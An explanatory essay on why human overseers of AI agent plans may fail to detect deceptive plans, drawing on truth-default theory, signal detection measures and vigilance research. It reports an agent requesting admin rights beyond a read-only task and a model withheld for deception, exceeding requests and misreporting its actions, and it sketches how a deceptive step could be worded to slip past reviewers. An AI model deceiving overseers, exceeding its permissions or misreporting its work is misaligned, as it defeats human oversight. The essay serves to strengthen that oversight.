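# Truth-default theory and the difficulty of staying suspicious through long document reviews

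## Reviewing long plans from an author who may be deceptive

According to truth-default theory, a theory of human communication, people take most of what they hear and read as honest and don't consider deception until something specific raises the possibility. Psychologists who study attention have separately found that people watching for a rare problem tend to catch fewer cases of it the longer they watch. Neither line of research began with AI, but both bear on the fairly new job of reading an AI system's long plan and deciding whether the system may carry it out. Telling the reader that the system may be deceptive is an obvious precaution, but it may not change how they read for more than a short time.

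### The task

An AI agent is a model that decides for itself how to do a task and which tools to use, according to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy article from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. An agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats. The simplest way to keep a person in charge is to have the agent ask before each action, but a task can take dozens of actions, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out the repeated prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

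Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode, in which it shows the user its whole plan to edit, approve or refuse before it acts. Anthropic says this moves oversight from individual steps to the overall strategy, where users tend to want to exercise judgement. That seems right for catching misunderstandings, but it is less reassuring if the plan's author may be deceptive, because a plan can have a sound strategy and one bad step.

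Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check stopped it. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Claude was hiding anything. But in a written plan, the same action would take up only one line, which a deceptive author could word as "assign the billing role".

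Suppose an overseer, a person who reads an AI system's plans and can approve, question or stop them, reads 40 plans of 30 steps each in a day, or 1,200 steps. Working eight hours without a break, the overseer would have 12 minutes per plan and 24 seconds per step, including the time to look up whatever the step refers to. The load could be higher, since refused plans come back. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users refuse 39% of the plans they see, and at that rate about 16 of the 40 would return for a second reading.

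A plan is deceptive, as the term is used here, if its author wrote it to leave the overseer with a false belief about what the agent will do or why. Honest mistakes don't count, though they are presumably far more common. The difference matters because people can read a plan critically without ever asking whether it is honest. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise programming agents. The developers drafted plans with the agent, sent them back for more detail, and asked why the agent had proposed two classes or a particular folder layout, all of which tested whether the plan was good. Several then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent went on to do, and relied on it to reduce the work of reviewing code. Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning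 while it worked.

So if a reviewer misses a false step when reading the plan, it may not face much challenge later. The interviews can't show how often that happens. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviewees mostly gave their agents small tasks, so a 30-step plan is a harder case than the ones they described.

Careful reading also has limits. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat success at catching errors as partly dependent on how detectable the errors are. If an agent leaves the harmful step out of the plan, the overseer has nothing to find. Research on readers can help only with deception that is detectable in the text, such as a vague phrase where the other steps are exact, a permission that the task doesn't need, or a step that contradicts an earlier one.

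People still have reasons to read plans themselves. Anthropic has handed many single approvals to an automated check, which became the default for several groups of Claude Code users in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as Gaube and colleagues note.

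### Grounds for suspicion

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown what OpenAI viewed as high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It had also gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) adds that in tests the model could fail to describe accurately what it had done, which matters to anyone who reads an agent's own account of its work. These problems seem to have come with a useful trait. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized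 behaviour.

This was one model, and its developer caught the problem before release, so the episode doesn't show how often the models that people actually use write deceptive plans. The share of deceptive items among all the items under review is called the base rate, and nobody knows it for AI plans. It may be very low. Still, a leading developer found deception in its own model serious enough to cancel a launch, and an organisation that runs agents could reasonably respond by giving its overseers an adversarial instruction to read each plan as if the author might be trying to deceive them.

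This instruction asks for suspicion, which is active uncertainty about whether the author is honest. Distrust goes further and expects the author's motives to be bad. An overseer who acted on thorough distrust would stop all 40 plans and make the agent useless. The most demanding kind of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe requires people to step in when the system is wrong and rely on it when it works well. Testing whether an instruction helps people do this therefore requires counting both the bad plans they approve and the good plans they stop.

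### Measuring how well an overseer detects deception

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure how well an overseer tells deceptive plans from honest ones. Flagging a deceptive plan is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Flagging an honest plan is a false alarm, and approving it is a correct acceptance. Two rates summarize all four outcomes: the hit rate H, the share of deceptive plans flagged, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of honest plans flagged. H alone doesn't measure skill, because an overseer can reach 100% by flagging everything.

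The theory pictures each plan as giving the reader some amount of evidence of deception. Honest plans give some too, since they contain clumsy wording and odd choices. In the standard version the amounts follow a bell curve for each kind of plan, the two curves have the same spread, and the curve for deceptive plans sits further along the scale. The reader has a cut-off somewhere on that scale and flags whatever exceeds it. Two numbers then describe the reader:

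d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the curves for deceptive and honest plans, and it measures how well the reader tells them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off, which sets how much evidence the reader needs before flagging a plan. A reader with a higher c flags fewer plans, both deceptive and honest.

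Suppose a test mixes 100 deceptive plans with 100 honest ones, and the overseer flags 84 of the deceptive plans and 16 of the honest ones. Then d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2, and c = −½(1 − 1) = 0. The overseer separates the two kinds of plan fairly well and has no bias towards accusing or accepting. An overseer with a d′ of 0 would do no better than flagging plans at random.

Published figures on the oversight of agents rarely allow this calculation. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. That is a hit rate of 13.6%, for single commands rather than plans. Without the same testers' false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether they failed to distinguish the dangerous command from the others or noticed something odd and approved it anyway. Anthropic also reports that ordinary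 users refuse 3% of permission prompts, but that figure can't serve as F, because those users are different people working on their own projects, and some of the commands they refused may have deserved it. The 39% refusal rate for plans has a similar problem. It suggests that people engage with plans much more than with prompts, but we don't know how many of the refused or approved plans were bad.

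An organisation that wanted to measure its own overseers would also have small samples. If two of the day's 40 plans were deceptive, the hit rate could only be 0, a half or 1, and z has no finite value at 0 or 1. Worse, a deceptive plan that gets through looks like an honest one in the records. The organisation would therefore need many days of reading and some seeded tests, in which it places known bad plans among the real ones.

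By the same arithmetic, if two of 40 plans were deceptive, the overseer from the example, with a d′ of 2, would flag about six honest plans and fewer than two deceptive ones. Most of this fairly capable reader's alarms would be false.

### Three ways to miss a deceptive plan

Suppose step 22 of the day's 35th plan gives the agent administrative control but is described as something harmless, and the overseer approves it. This could have happened in quite different ways.

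The overseer may have read step 22, understood it, and considered whether it was a sensible way to do the job, without ever asking whether the description was true. This is the truth-default, and it can happen even to a conscientious reader who isn't tired.

Perhaps the overseer's attention had fallen. They knew the author might be deceptive and would have recognised the problem at nine o'clock, but by the 35th plan they were reading steps without taking them in. Researchers call this decline in detection over time on a task the vigilance decrement.

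The overseer may instead have given this odd step the benefit of the doubt because, over months of honest plans, odd steps had turned out to have innocent explanations. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect.

Invented figures for an extreme case of each, on the same test of 200 plans, show how the measures would differ:

| Reader | Deceptive plans flagged (of 100) | Honest plans flagged (of 100) | d′ | c |
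| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert and suspicious | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Never doubts; flags a few plans for unrelated reasons | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Approves half the plans without taking them in | 42 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Reads everything but demands more evidence | 58 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

An inattentive reader and a reader who doesn't expect deception both catch far fewer deceptive plans than an alert reader. They have the same criterion and differ only in d′, the ability to tell deceptive plans from honest ones. The reader who doesn't expect deception still has this ability in full.

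A remedy for one of these failures can be useless for another. A reader who never doubts needs a trigger, meaning something that brings deception to mind. An adversarial instruction might provide one, but rest would not. A reader whose attention has gone already has the instruction, and repeating it might produce more flags on honest and deceptive plans alike without improving the reading. Fewer plans, shorter sessions or a second reader are more plausible remedies. An overseer who has learned to expect no deception may be rested and fully informed, and the expectation is even accurate, since nearly every plan so far has been honest. Changing it probably takes different experience, such as seeded tests with prompt feedback, or a change in the consequences of a miss compared with those of a false alarm.

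The timing of misses helps somewhat to tell the failures apart. Misses that are common from the first plan suggest that doubt never arises. Misses that increase through the day and drop the next morning suggest a problem with attention, while misses that increase over weeks, regardless of the hour, suggest a problem with expectation. In practice the causes overlap. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but by then the testers had both worked longer and seen a long run of harmless commands, so either could explain the drop. The early figure is more informative because about 83% of the dangerous commands got through before tiredness or a long harmless run in the session could explain much. The testers had not been told what the study was measuring.

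## How the truth-default works and what breaks it

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, set out truth-default theory in a 2014 article. The defence lawyer Targow (2020) later put the article before the Supreme Court of California in a murder case, in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*. It contains 14 propositions about how often people lie, why they do it, when others believe them, and how lies come to light. The propositions that matter most to an overseer describe how a reader moves from passive belief to judging that the author is deceiving them. They also describe how the reader can return to belief, which is a problem for an overseer with 40 plans to read.

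### From belief to suspicion and back

A reader in the truth-default believes a text without considering whether its author is honest. Levine compares this with the psychologist Dan Gilbert's model of belief, in which people accept information as they take it in and reject it only later, if at all.

Leaving this state takes a trigger, such as a contradiction or a warning from someone else. If the trigger is strong enough, or several add up, the reader crosses a first threshold and becomes suspicious, then scrutinises the message and looks for evidence about it, in memory or elsewhere. A weak trigger may bring deception to mind without making the reader suspicious. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for general readers, Levine mentions a book of his and remarks that his readers won't have wondered until then whether he really wrote it. He expects most of them not to take the question seriously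 even after he raises it.

A suspicious reader needs enough evidence to cross a second threshold, which Levine presumes to be higher, before concluding that the author is deceiving. If the evidence instead clears the author, the reader actively judges the message honest. Often the evidence does neither. Proposition 9 in Levine's 2014 article allows the reader then to stay suspicious or slip back into the truth-default, but Levine writes in his commentary on it that suspicion "will not be retained indefinitely" and that a person who doesn't find enough evidence of deceit eventually goes back to believing.

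Suppose the overseer gets an adversarial instruction and then reads a plan in which step 7 asks for a permission that looks a little broad. The overseer investigates but can't tell whether the task needs the permission. If Levine is right, the suspicion will lapse because the search found too little, even though nothing has shown the author to be honest. A well-hidden deceptive step also leaves little to find, so failed searches are likely to reduce suspicion whether or not the plans are honest.

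Levine doesn't say how long this takes, so it could happen by the second plan or not until the next week. He defines suspicion as uncertainty about a communication, whereas an adversarial instruction is about an author. He therefore leaves open whether an overseer who has cleared one plan would start the next one suspicious.

The evidence is thin here too. For the propositions about triggers and thresholds, Levine cites studies in which people became less believing when a third party prompted them, or when the speaker had an apparent motive to lie or a dishonest-looking manner. He also cites a study of how people discover lies in everyday life. As he describes them, none of these studies followed suspicious people until their suspicion ended, so the return to belief is a plausible prediction rather than a finding.

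*The power of political journalists as deception detectors* tests whether a politician can win back voters after a journalist's accusation. In the study, 259 voters reacted to the politician in much the same way whether or not the politician refuted a false charge of evasion. The exceptions were voters who thought the politician's manner was either very deceptive or hardly deceptive at all. A denial alone, then, did little to restore belief. But voters watching one interview are in a different position from a reader whose suspicion fades over hours while nobody denies anything.

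Levine's two thresholds correspond only loosely to the criterion c, which is a single cut-off for flagging. An overseer who flags only plans they judge deceptive has set the cut-off at the higher threshold. An overseer who may send a plan back with a question on suspicion alone has set it nearer the lower threshold, and will query more honest plans as a result. An organisation can choose between these policies, but the choice doesn't affect a reader who is still in the truth-default, because that reader isn't weighing evidence of deception.

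### What could trigger suspicion in a written plan

Levine lists five triggers and says there may be others. Some could come from the text of a plan, but most require something from outside the plan that the overseer or someone else has to supply.

| Trigger | Example in plan review | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A motive to deceive | The overseer would probably refuse the step if the plan described it honestly | The overseer's knowledge of the task and the agent |
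| Behaviour that looks dishonest | One vague phrase among exact ones | The wording of the plan |
| Incoherence | Step 4 promises read-only access, and step 22 edits a record | The overseer remembering step 4 |
| Conflict with known facts | "The billing role" grants full control of the account | The overseer knowing or looking up what the role allows |
| A third party's warning | An adversarial instruction, or an alert from an automated check | Someone outside the exchange |

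A plan has no face or tone of voice, so it provides little of the second trigger. Levine wouldn't consider this much of a loss, because he argues that how honest people seem has little to do with how honest they are. He also argues that judges become more accurate when they compare what someone says with outside facts, and that this is generally more useful than checking whether a message is consistent with itself.

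Experiments support him on this. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) summarises eight by Blair and colleagues. Judges who saw only the speaker's behaviour were right 57% of the time, while those who also had information about the context were right 75% of the time. The effect of knowing a motive can be larger still. For *Overlooking the Obvious* (2013), Bond, Howard and colleagues devised an incentive that predicted who would lie. In one of their experiments, judges were right 51% of the time when they saw only the speakers, 76% when they saw the speakers and knew the incentive, and 97% when they knew the incentive but didn't see the speakers.

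The judges in the middle group had all the information that the most accurate judges had, but did worse because they also watched the speakers. The researchers had designed the incentive to be informative, and an overseer will rarely have such a clear clue. Still, an overseer who knows that an agent would get further by hiding a step in its plan could similarly forget this while reading 30 confident, well-organised steps.

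*How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* points the same way for written accounts. People judged three statements about sexual harassment, and most of those given no background information believed all three. Learning of a possible motive to lie made people less likely to believe a statement, but not when it was of high quality, as measured by a method that scores features such as detail. Language models produce detailed, orderly text easily, so a motive might be a weak trigger for suspicion of a well-written plan. However, the statements in the study weren't plans and came with no record to check them against.

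The trigger Levine trusts most, a conflict with known facts, is also hard to find in time. An overseer can notice that the plan misdescribes the billing role only if they already know what the role allows or look it up. In Levine's sequence, people start looking things up after they become suspicious, so a reader in the truth-default skips the check that would have made them suspicious.

In ordinary life, luck often helps people detect lies. Over ten weeks, Sánchez and colleagues asked participants to fill in a survey each time they felt they had detected a lie. Many detections were unexpected, and often came from something other than the liar's behaviour. Their hypothetical example is a man who believes his girlfriend is at home studying until he sees a photograph of her at a party. In pooled results from four earlier studies, 82% of the reported signs came from sources other than behaviour.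 In a study by Park and colleagues, people had typically discovered the lie hours, weeks or months after hearing it. An overseer can't count on having that long, because the agent may act within minutes of approval.

Targow made a related argument in the murder case. The trial court had postponed the defence's opening statement until after the prosecution's case, so jurors heard a key witness before they knew the competing story that might have made them doubt her. This is a lawyer's argument, not a test of the theory, but the jurors were much like an overseer who reads a plan before looking at the system it will change.

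A warning doesn't require the overseer to know the right fact, and it can come before they start reading. But its source may matter. In the study of political interviews, voters seemed to believe the accusing journalist automatically. By contrast, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that the more confident an AI was that a statement was deceptive, the more participants leaned towards judging it truthful. If overseers react the same way to an automated monitor, its most confident alerts could be the least effective.

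### How people judge honesty when someone asks them to

Most of the evidence on truth-bias comes from experiments in which people know that some messages are lies and have to say which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges and 6,651 messages. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged one message from each of 16 strangers. Messages typically lasted 52 seconds, and usually half of them were lies.

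The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Levine calls this gap the veracity effect. It follows from truth-bias, because people who lean towards "honest" will be right more often about honest messages. The average d′, which measures how well the judges told lies from truths, was 0.24, so they could barely tell them apart. The rates for truths and lies give a c, the measure of bias, of about 0.17, which means the judges leaned only slightly towards belief.

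That is far from a reader who never thinks of deception. Levine's explanation is that an experimenter who asks people to judge honesty has already triggered them to consider deception, so truth-bias should be much stronger where nobody asks. This seems right, but it weakens his argument. If the experiments end the truth-default before they start measuring, their results show how people judge without it, not that it exists.

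Bond and DePaulo also found that studies differed mainly in how ready people were to accuse, and much less in how well they told lies from truths. Where judges caught more lies, they also misjudged more truths, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths. Hiring less trusting overseers probably wouldn't improve detection. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* found no link between how trusting people were and how they judged truth. It also cites an earlier replication in which more trusting people believed more but were no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

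Some comparisons in the meta-analysis are relevant to written plans. Judges who read transcripts were about as accurate as judges who heard the speaker, so the lack of a voice makes little difference. Preparation helped liars somewhat, since judges were slightly less accurate on planned messages than on unplanned ones in experiments that varied it. Judges who had already seen a sender got 56% right, against 52% for those who hadn't, but across studies they also judged a slightly larger share of messages honest. An overseer who reads the same model's plans every day may well become both better at judging them and more inclined to believe them.

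The 54% figure is a poor guide to how accurate overseers will be, because the judges mostly heard less than a minute of a stranger talking and had nothing to check it against. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that deliberate thought improves accuracy when the content of a message is informative. The content of a plan often is, since an overseer can find out what a role allows or whether a file exists. Questioning helps too. Levine's 2014 article describes work in which experts who could freely question possible cheaters were right more than 90% of the time. But checking and questioning can only help if the overseer thinks to do them.

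### Why believing usually works

Levine thinks the truth-default is useful on the whole. If people had to verify everything they heard, communication would be too slow to be worth much, and most of what they hear is honest anyway. In a representative survey of 1,000 people that he ran with Kim Serota and Franklin Boster, the most common number of lies in the past 24 hours was zero, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies. Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan later followed 632 people for 91 days. About three quarters of them lied infrequently throughout, although individuals lied more on some days than on others.

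How well belief works depends on the base rate. Levine and Hee Sun Park put this in a simple formula:

accuracy = (share of honest messages × accuracy on honest messages) + (share of deceptive messages × accuracy on deceptive messages)

In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, people correctly judged 61% of honest messages and 47% of deceptive ones. When half the messages are honest, overall accuracy is 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47%, or 54%. If two plans in 40 were deceptive, the same judge would score 0.95 × 61% + 0.05 × 47%, or about 60%, with no more skill, and an overseer who believed every plan would score 95%.

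That overseer would also have approved both deceptive plans. Levine argues that the benefits of easy communication far outweigh the harm from occasional deceit. This is persuasive for conversation, where most lies are small and people can repair much of the damage. It's less persuasive when a single approval can hand over control of an account, so the truth-default may be a bad habit for this job even if it's a good one in general.

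### How often people think about honesty unprompted

To find out whether the truth-default exists, researchers have to learn what people are thinking without asking them about honesty. David Clare and Levine had participants watch recorded interviews in which people talked about their own lives, and write down their thoughts either before or after answering a question about honesty. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, reports that participants mentioned honesty or deception for 4.23% of messages when they wrote their thoughts first, and for 23.93% when the question came first. In a second experiment, where participants interviewed someone face to face and gave their thoughts aloud, the figures were under 1% and 8.46%.

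These results are the most direct evidence for the theory, but thought-listing evidently misses many thoughts about honesty. Participants who had just answered a question about a message's honesty had surely considered it, yet they mentioned it for only about a quarter of the messages. If unprompted participants were equally likely to write such a thought down, they would have considered honesty for about 18% of the messages in the first experiment (4.23 divided by 23.93) and for under 12% in the second. This correction is rough, and the true figures could be higher or lower. Honesty still doesn't come up for most messages, but "rarely" may be a better description than "almost never".

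Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore used a similar method in 2020 with online video. Each participant watched one of six clips, which included educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an over-the-top satirical one. Participants then listed their thoughts, and the researchers ran an automated search of these for words about deception. Only the satire produced much disbelief, and not in everyone. It's a little surprising that the political speeches didn't, since people so readily say that politicians lie. Believing that a certain sort of speaker is generally untrustworthy may not be enough to make people question a particular message.

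Clare tested whether higher stakes make people think more about honesty by showing 186 undergraduates a recorded job interview. Some learned that the applicant wanted a place on a student advisory board, which could affect the students' own lives, and others that the job was a research assistantship, which couldn't. The higher stakes didn't reliably make the students think more about honesty. An instruction to watch for dishonesty did, though not by much. Clare allows that the study may have been too small, or its measures too crude, to pick up an effect of stakes. Even so, an organisation shouldn't assume that marking a plan "high risk" will make overseers wonder whether it is true, since they may only read it more carefully for mistakes.

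### A rival account: belief as an informed guess

The psychologist Chris Street thinks people have no truth-default. In *ALIED*, short for Adaptive Lie Detector, Street (2015) argues that they make a sensible guess from whatever information they have. This can be specific to the statement, such as a confession or a document that contradicts it, or general, such as the knowledge that most people are honest or that salespeople often aren't. People rely on specific information when it is good and on general information otherwise. Behaviour is only a weak sign of lying, so in most settings people use general information and guess that the speaker is honest, because most people are. Where people expect lies, the same process should make them lean towards disbelief.

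Odds can illustrate this, though the numbers here are invented and the arithmetic isn't Street's. Suppose an overseer thinks that 5% of plans are deceptive, which is odds of 1 to 19. A clumsy phrase that is twice as common in deceptive plans as in honest ones raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%, and the overseer reasonably keeps believing the plan is honest. A record that is 200 times as common with deceptive plans raises the original odds to 200 to 19, or about 91%. If the overseer had expected half of all plans to be deceptive, the clumsy phrase alone would have raised the probability of deception to about 67%.

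Some evidence supports Street's view that belief shifts with context. Police officers, who tend to expect lies, judge more statements to be lies than they should. Sánchez and colleagues describe an experiment by Street and colleagues in which participants relied more on general information as the specific cues became less informative. When the setting suggests lying, people can judge a statement to be a lie as quickly and easily as they judge it to be true. Street takes this as evidence against a fixed default, because a fixed default should make disbelief slower.

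In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary on his website, Levine says he has never seen a bias towards disbelief in his own data, even among people he had made highly suspicious. The two sets of findings are compatible if police officers have stronger grounds for expecting lies than students in a laboratory. But the findings suggest that a moderate push towards suspicion weakens belief without reversing it.

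The speed of disbelief doesn't settle much between the accounts, since participants in those experiments were asked to judge truth, and Levine would say that the request had already ended the default. Street also concedes that it's unclear whether Levine's theory implies that disbelief takes more effort. Clare's experiments don't settle the question either, because people may seldom think about honesty after long experience has taught them that it is seldom worth thinking about, which would fit Street's account well.

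Street also objects, fairly, that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that makes someone suspicious can count as a trigger after the fact. One could class the satirical news report as a "conflict with known facts", for example, but it would have been hard to say beforehand how absurd the report had to be to raise suspicion. The theory can still be tested, because it predicts that unprompted people will rarely mention honesty, and the thought-listing experiments could have shown otherwise.

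A long review could test the two accounts against each other. Suppose researchers truthfully tell readers that half of 40 plans are deceptive, and give them no feedback. If Levine is right about the return to belief, readers who keep finding too little evidence should eventually stop looking, whatever they were told at the start. On Street's account, they should keep doubting for as long as they believe the figure. The researchers would have to watch what readers did, such as whether they opened the records a plan referred to, because asking readers what they were thinking would itself be a trigger.

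Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to treat the two accounts as covering different stages. Levine has better evidence about whether people think to question someone's honesty, and Street about how they judge it once they do.

### Whether the theory applies to AI authors

Levine developed the theory to explain how people deal with other people. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) extends it to AI, beginning with students who used references that an AI had made up. Levine argues that the truth-default leaves people open to misinformation, and calls fact-checking the gold standard for finding out whether something is true.

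A made-up reference isn't necessarily deceptive. In the 2014 article, communication can be inaccurate and still honest if it has no deceptive purpose. Levine's definition of deception also doesn't require conscious intent; a message is deceptive if its purpose or function is to mislead someone. This is useful with AI because a reviewer can ask whether a plan functions to mislead its reader without first deciding whether the model has intentions in the human sense.

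The difference between falsehood and deception also matters for triggers. Nearly everyone who works with AI knows that it makes mistakes, but this knowledge may keep readers alert only to mistakes and not to deception, as seems to have happened with the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed.

Levine's claims about readers probably carry over to AI-written plans better than his claims about authors. He expects most people to be honest because they need a reason to lie, because parents, religions and laws discourage lying, and because a small minority tell most of the lies. These reasons don't transfer neatly to a language model. Training takes the place of upbringing, and developers can't fully verify the results. One model may also write plans for thousands of overseers. If it tends to deceive in a certain situation, it may deceive everyone who meets that situation, so it is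 little reassurance that most human lies come from a few people. It may nearly always be right to believe an AI's plans, but the research on human honesty can't establish that.

Motives are also harder to see in a model. People doubt a job applicant or an accused person because they can see what that person would gain by lying. An agent under strong pressure to finish its task may have a reason to describe a step in whatever way gets it approved. OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra had become both more persistent and more deceptive, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. An overseer who has never thought of completing the task as a motive will miss this trigger for suspicion.

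*Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) suggests that fluent machine-written text may be weakening people's general presumption that writing is honest. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, in which people judging information online rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. This seriously challenges the idea that people believe by default everywhere. It fits Street's account, in which people who expect falsehoods online should doubt more. But judging whether information is true when asked is again different from reading it with no such question in mind, so the result doesn't show that online readers doubt spontaneously.

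Having another model read the plans wouldn't avoid bias. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) tested AI lie detectors built on seven theories of deception. Their overall accuracy was 54.5%, practically the same as for models without a theory. But the choice of theory greatly changed how many messages the detectors judged honest. The figure was 88.1% for a detector built on truth-default theory and 32.2% for one built on a theory about checkable details.

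*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on how people respond to AI over repeated encounters. Participants answered reasoning questions with two options each, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. The researchers had instructed the AI advisers to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. They also trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83% to 65%.

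High initial trust that falls only when something goes wrong fits a truth-default. It also fits Street's view, on which participants would have started out thinking that AI is generally accurate and revised that belief with experience. Deferring to the advice was also fairly sensible, because the questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right on average. And participants who stopped following bad advice may have thought the adviser was mistaken, without suspecting deceit.

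The participants needed feedback to adjust their trust. When the researchers showed them the correct answer after each conversation, they followed advisers with a good record 67% of the time and advisers with a bad record 21% of the time. When they weren't shown the answers, an AI that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than one that had always been right. They had talked with the AI for up to five minutes about each question, but couldn't tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one from the conversations alone. An overseer who approves a deceptive plan and never learns of the deception lacks the same feedback.

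## How readers check a text while they read it

A reader who never wonders whether an author is honest can still notice that a sentence is false, and may then start to doubt the author. Whether this happens depends on how the reader processes a sentence between reading it and believing it.

### Belief first, rejection second

René Descartes held that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Baruch Spinoza held that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) sided with Spinoza in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* and illustrated the difference with two libraries. The first, which follows Descartes, puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on nonfiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has assessed. The second, which follows Spinoza, tags only fiction, which saves work but makes a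 new novel look like nonfiction until someone tags it.

Readers who believe a statement before checking it and readers who check it first would give the same answers if they had time to finish, so Gilbert and his colleagues interrupted people. They showed 35 students sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly about Hopi words. The word "true" or "false" followed most of the sentences. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the false sentences when no tone had sounded and 35% when one had. For true sentences, the figures were 55% and 58%.

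The students don't seem to have guessed "true" whenever their memory failed, because they called only 3% of entirely new sentences true and 8% false. But the interruption didn't always make them believe a false sentence. The share of false sentences they called true rose from 21% to 33%, which narrowly missed statistical significance and accounts for 12 of the 20 points of accuracy they lost. They could also answer that they had received no information about a sentence or had never seen it.

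An overseer could make the same mistake after looking up the billing role and finding that the plan misdescribes it. If a colleague's message interrupts the overseer at that moment, the overseer may later remember the plan's description as correct.

A second experiment bears more directly on adversarial instructions. Women watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the man was really happy. Interruption reduced their later accuracy on the false smiles from 65% to 35%, and knowing in advance that a smile was false made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people can't easily adopt a sceptical stance that makes them represent information as false from the start. If they are right, warning overseers before they read may not help much. But the evidence is slight, because the analysis covered only 18 women, and each saw just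 one interrupted false smile with advance notice and one without.

In the third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged statements about it. They correctly judged 83% of the false statements they hadn't seen before, but only 76% of those they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier. Their accuracy improved when they had already had a chance to judge a statement properly. This suggests that skimming a plan for the gist before reviewing it might do some harm, although an overseer would wait longer than ten seconds between the two, and the steps of a real plan mean more to an overseer than facts about an imaginary animal.

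In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone tested whether false information also affects decisions. According to Marsh and Yang (2017), participants played the judge in robbery cases and read reports with true statements in black and false ones in red. In one report the false statements made the crime worse, for example by giving the robber a gun, and in another they made it less serious. While reading, half the participants also had to look for the digit 5 in strings of numbers.

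In one 1993 experiment, people read about a crime and recommended a prison term, some while doing a second task. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on rationality, readers with the second task recommended an average of 5.83 years when false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it worse. Readers without the second task recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively. In another of the 1993 experiments, time pressure also led people to believe false information about a college student.

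The busy readers gave weight to statements even though the ink marked them as false. An overseer with 24 seconds per step is also under time pressure, and has to find the false statements without such marks.

### When readers can reject a sentence at once

The students in the first experiment knew nothing about twyrins, so they had no reason to doubt a statement except the word "false". In *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann repeated the experiment with statements about the real world. Their 36 students could be sure that "Soft soap is edible" was false, but had weak beliefs or none about "Toothpaste contains sulfur". The students again learned whether each statement was true, and a tone interrupted half of the trials.

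| False statements | Correct later, without interruption | Correct later, with interruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonsense words (Gilbert and colleagues) | 55% | 35% |
| Real facts, weak knowledge (Richter and colleagues) | 55% | 45% |
| Real facts, strong knowledge (Richter and colleagues) | 83% | 79% |

Interruption clearly did harm only where the students knew little. It may also have done a little harm with familiar facts, where the small drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

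Two further experiments suggest that people reject obvious falsehoods without trying to. Students saw short sentences one word at a time and had to say whether a given word was spelled correctly, which has nothing to do with whether the sentence is true. In the first of these experiments, they took an average of 744 milliseconds to approve a correctly spelled last word if the sentence was true, and 893 if it was false. The falsehood seems to have prepared them to answer "no", making it harder to answer "yes".

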